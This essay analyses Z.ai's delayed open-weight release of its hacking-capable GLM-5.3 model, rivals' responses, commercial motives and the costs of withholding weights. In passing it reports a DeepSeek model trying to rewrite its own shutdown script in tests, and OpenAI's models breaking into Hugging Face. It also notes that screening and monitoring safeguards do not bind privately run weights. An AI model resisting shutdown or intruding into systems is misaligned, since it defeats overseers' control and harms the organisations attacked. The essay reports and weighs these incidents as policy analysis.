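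Baptista and Chen, reporting for Reuters, describe a "trusted access" programme that would limit the most sensitive hacking functions to verified users. They note that Z.ai's wording echoed Anthropic's Project Glasswing. But the delay in releasing the weights didn't stop all other use. While the weights were still unreleased, *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* listed subscriptions from $18 a month and a paid service for developers.

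Other models had only partly matched GLM-5.3. In Z.ai's own results, it barely beat a new version of DeepSeek V4-Pro on CyberGym, by 84.5% to 83.3%, but it led Kimi K3 by 54.4% to 32.2% on ExploitBench. For two weeks, the delay kept attackers from privately running a model that was better at building exploits than the open alternatives. This benefit came from denying them a capability and doesn't depend on any argument about precedent.

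Stronger safeguards may do little once the weights are published. According to ChinaTechNews' *China’s Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Anthropic’s Mythos 5 in Cyber Defence* (2026), Z.ai had added systems to screen risky requests and monitor the model's work, and had trained it to reject malicious tasks. None of these measures would constrain someone who ran the weights privately, and Axios reports that Z.ai acknowledged it would have no control over how people changed or used the published model.

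The two weeks were therefore mainly useful to defenders. When Z.ai announced GLM-5.3, it had disclosed only 53 of the 2,436 vulnerabilities it had found and was keeping the rest secret, according to news.baeke.info (2026). Disclosing the rest within two weeks would have meant about 170 disclosures a day. Some of the secret flaws may already have had fixes, but most maintainers could hardly have finished in time.

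On 17 August, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, warned in *The Defender's Window* that an open model due at the end of the month seemed likely to "significantly accelerate the threat landscape". The post didn't name GLM-5.3 but linked to its launch page. It urged organisations to start immediately using AI to check their systems, beginning with those exposed to the internet. Brockman gave the example of asking ChatGPT to examine a simple personal website, where it found 13 problems in about 15 minutes and fixed them in an hour.

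This is how a delay is supposed to help defenders, since the release date gave them a deadline. A small organisation could do a lot in two weeks if its problems were like Brockman's. But the post also advertised OpenAI's products, and Brockman's immediate reason for writing it was that OpenAI's models had broken into Hugging Face. The break-in alone might have led many readers to act. Nobody has published figures on how many organisations fixed flaws because of GLM-5.3's release date.

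Gabriel Wagner of Concordia AI, the Chinese safety organisation, knew of no Chinese lab that had previously given safety as a public reason for delaying the release of weights. Wagner thought the delay showed that the management of open-weight risks in China was "becoming more sophisticated". Concordia AI later wrote a risk framework with Z.ai, so it isn't a detached observer, but nobody seems to have produced an earlier example of such a delay.

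### Did anyone follow?

The clearest candidate is DeepSeek, which published a 12-page risk policy on 3 December 2026. TechNode's *DeepSeek sets safety conditions for releasing its most capable model weights* (2026) reported it the next day. ChinaTechNews' *DeepSeek Isn't Ditching Open-Source AI* (2026) explains that DeepSeek will approve the release of a model's weights separately from its online service, so a model that is safe enough to host may still be too risky to publish. DeepSeek will compare each candidate with the strongest downloadable model and with leading closed ones.

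The timing fits the idea that Z.ai set a precedent, but there are other explanations. About a week before DeepSeek released its policy, Concordia AI reported that a DeepSeek model had tried to rewrite its own shutdown script in 40% of tests without the provider's safeguards and in 12% with them. The policy also refers to danger categories from a framework by Concordia AI and the Shanghai AI Laboratory. DeepSeek may have been responding to either of these, and might have written the same policy even if Z.ai had published GLM-5.3 on the first day.

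A comparison with the strongest downloadable model could also make it easier to release weights that others have matched. DeepSeek's policy is a sign of caution about new capabilities, but it doesn't show that the company would withhold a model to set an example.

MiniMax, another Chinese developer, seems to have gone further. *Chinese AI firms strengthen security measures, including delaying release of parameters* (Ma, 2026) reported on 8 December that MiniMax had restricted some capabilities in the public version of its M4 model and would offer them only to a limited set of Chinese research institutions. The company said M4 had broken published cryptographic schemes that nobody was known to have broken. So M4, like GLM-5.3 on ExploitBench, appears to have had abilities that other open models lacked.

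Chinese companies may also be responding to their government. In *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?*, Webster (2026) points out that Xi Jinping's speech in July encouraged open source but also called for "security and controllability", and argues that China hasn't decided how to balance the two. A company that delays a release voluntarily may hope to avoid a stricter rule. Z.ai, DeepSeek and MiniMax could all have independently become more careful for this reason.

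There is no good evidence that American companies loosened access to their own hacking models after GLM-5.3. If they had, Z.ai's eventual release would have had a larger effect than that of its weights alone. In April, OpenAI had offered a version of GPT-5.4 for defensive security work. *Trusted access for the next era of cyber defense* (Willison, 2026) describes how users could get fewer refusals by verifying their identity with a government ID. In August, Brockman was still directing defenders to that programme, and wrote that OpenAI was strengthening its safety requirements after the Hugging Face incident.

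Brockman wrote this before Z.ai published the weights, so it is little evidence of what happened afterwards. Anthropic moved towards more caution in late November, when it paused new releases. A proper answer would require comparing who could use these models, and which requests the companies refused, before and after the end of August. Companies could also relax access for good reasons, such as helping defenders who now face attackers with GLM-5.3.

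### Commercial motives

Delaying a release is evidence that a developer is careful only if careless developers are less likely to delay. Suppose half of all developers are careful and always delay a dangerous model. If 10% of careless developers also delay, a developer that delays has a 91% chance of being careful. If delaying is profitable and 80% of careless developers do it, that chance falls to 56%, barely above the initial 50%.

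Open-weight developers have a commercial reason to delay publishing a model's weights, because nobody else can sell access to the model until they do. Delays of several days are common in recent launches, even when the developer doesn't mention safety.

| Model | Launch in 2026 | Weights | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 | 13 June | 16 June | 3 days |
| Kimi K3 | 17 July | Planned for 27 July | 10 days |
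| GLM-5.3 | 14 August | Late August | About 14 days |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | 23 October | 4 November | 12 days |

*GLM-5.2 is probably the most powerful text-only open weights LLM* (Willison, 2026) gives the dates for that model, and Scientific American gives those for Kimi K3. Z.ai's wait before releasing weights was 11 days longer for GLM-5.3 than for GLM-5.2, but only about four days longer than the wait Moonshot planned for Kimi K3. Moonshot had so many customers for Kimi K3 that it stopped accepting new subscriptions three days after the launch. The length of Z.ai's delay is therefore weak evidence of restraint. Its vetted partners and public explanation are better evidence, because it needed neither to sell subscriptions.

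In 2019, some researchers dismissed OpenAI's decision to withhold GPT-2 as a publicity stunt. EleutherAI objected more sharply over GPT-3, arguing that large companies gave up almost nothing by keeping a model behind a paid service and claiming a contribution to safety. These criticisms don't prove that the safety concerns were insincere, since companies can have both commercial and safety motives. A company's precedent can still influence others, but rivals who suspect a sales strategy have less reason to follow it.

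The company could send a more convincing signal if it gave something up, for example by keeping a model off its paid service as well as withholding the weights, or by letting an outside body decide when to publish. Z.ai did neither. It also announced the release date in advance, which gave it an incentive to publish on time whatever its tests found.

### Advertising the danger

Announcing that a model is too dangerous to publish can attract the people the company is worried about. *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (2019), OpenAI's report on GPT-2, described online discussion of misuse and attributed it largely to media attention. The people discussing misuse showed little ability to carry it out, so the attention probably did no great harm in that case.

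Publicity about withholding a model could matter more when an equal model is already public but people who would misuse it don't yet know about it. If a company announces that it is withholding model B because of its hacking skills, and journalists add that the public model A is just as good, the company has helped to advertise A. Z.ai similarly told attackers in its announcement which model to look out for and roughly when they could download it.

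Keeping quiet would avoid this problem but would also give up most of the benefits, because rivals can't follow a precedent they haven't heard of and defenders can't prepare for an unannounced release. A company can reduce the conflict by privately telling software maintainers about specific flaws and saying less publicly about how well the model exploits them. Z.ai kept most of the vulnerabilities it had found secret but published its model's hacking scores.

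### What users and researchers lose

Vanya Cohen of the OpenGPT-2 team told MIT Technology Review that withholding GPT-2 slowed research on countermeasures more than it slowed copying. EleutherAI's Stella Biderman complained in a statement to US senators that withholding models like GPT-3 had held back research into their limitations and biases.

OpenAI had reduced the first of these drawbacks. In May 2019, it published samples of text from all four sizes of GPT-2, including the full model, so researchers could train detectors without the weights. Four research organisations also had access to the full model. OpenAI's detector caught about 95% of the full model's text, which the company considered too low for the detector to be used alone. But researchers can't use samples to study how a model works internally or how retraining changes it, which was the research EleutherAI cared about.

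Withholding can also leave people with a worse model. Suppose 200,000 people use model A because model B's weights are withheld. If A seriously harms one user in 10,000 each year and B would harm one in 20,000, withholding B leads to ten additional cases a year. The added harm is smaller if most of those people can use B through a paid service, and larger if they need to run the model themselves. Models with similar dangerous abilities can still differ in how often they harm users, as the wide range of refusal scores in Inkling's assessment suggests.

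Strict controls can similarly hinder defenders. Hugging Face turned to GLM-5.2 after the break-in by OpenAI's models because safeguards had stopped leading American models from helping. This open alternative was available and good enough. If the investigation had needed capabilities that only the closed models had, Hugging Face would have had to persuade their developers to grant it special access during the incident.
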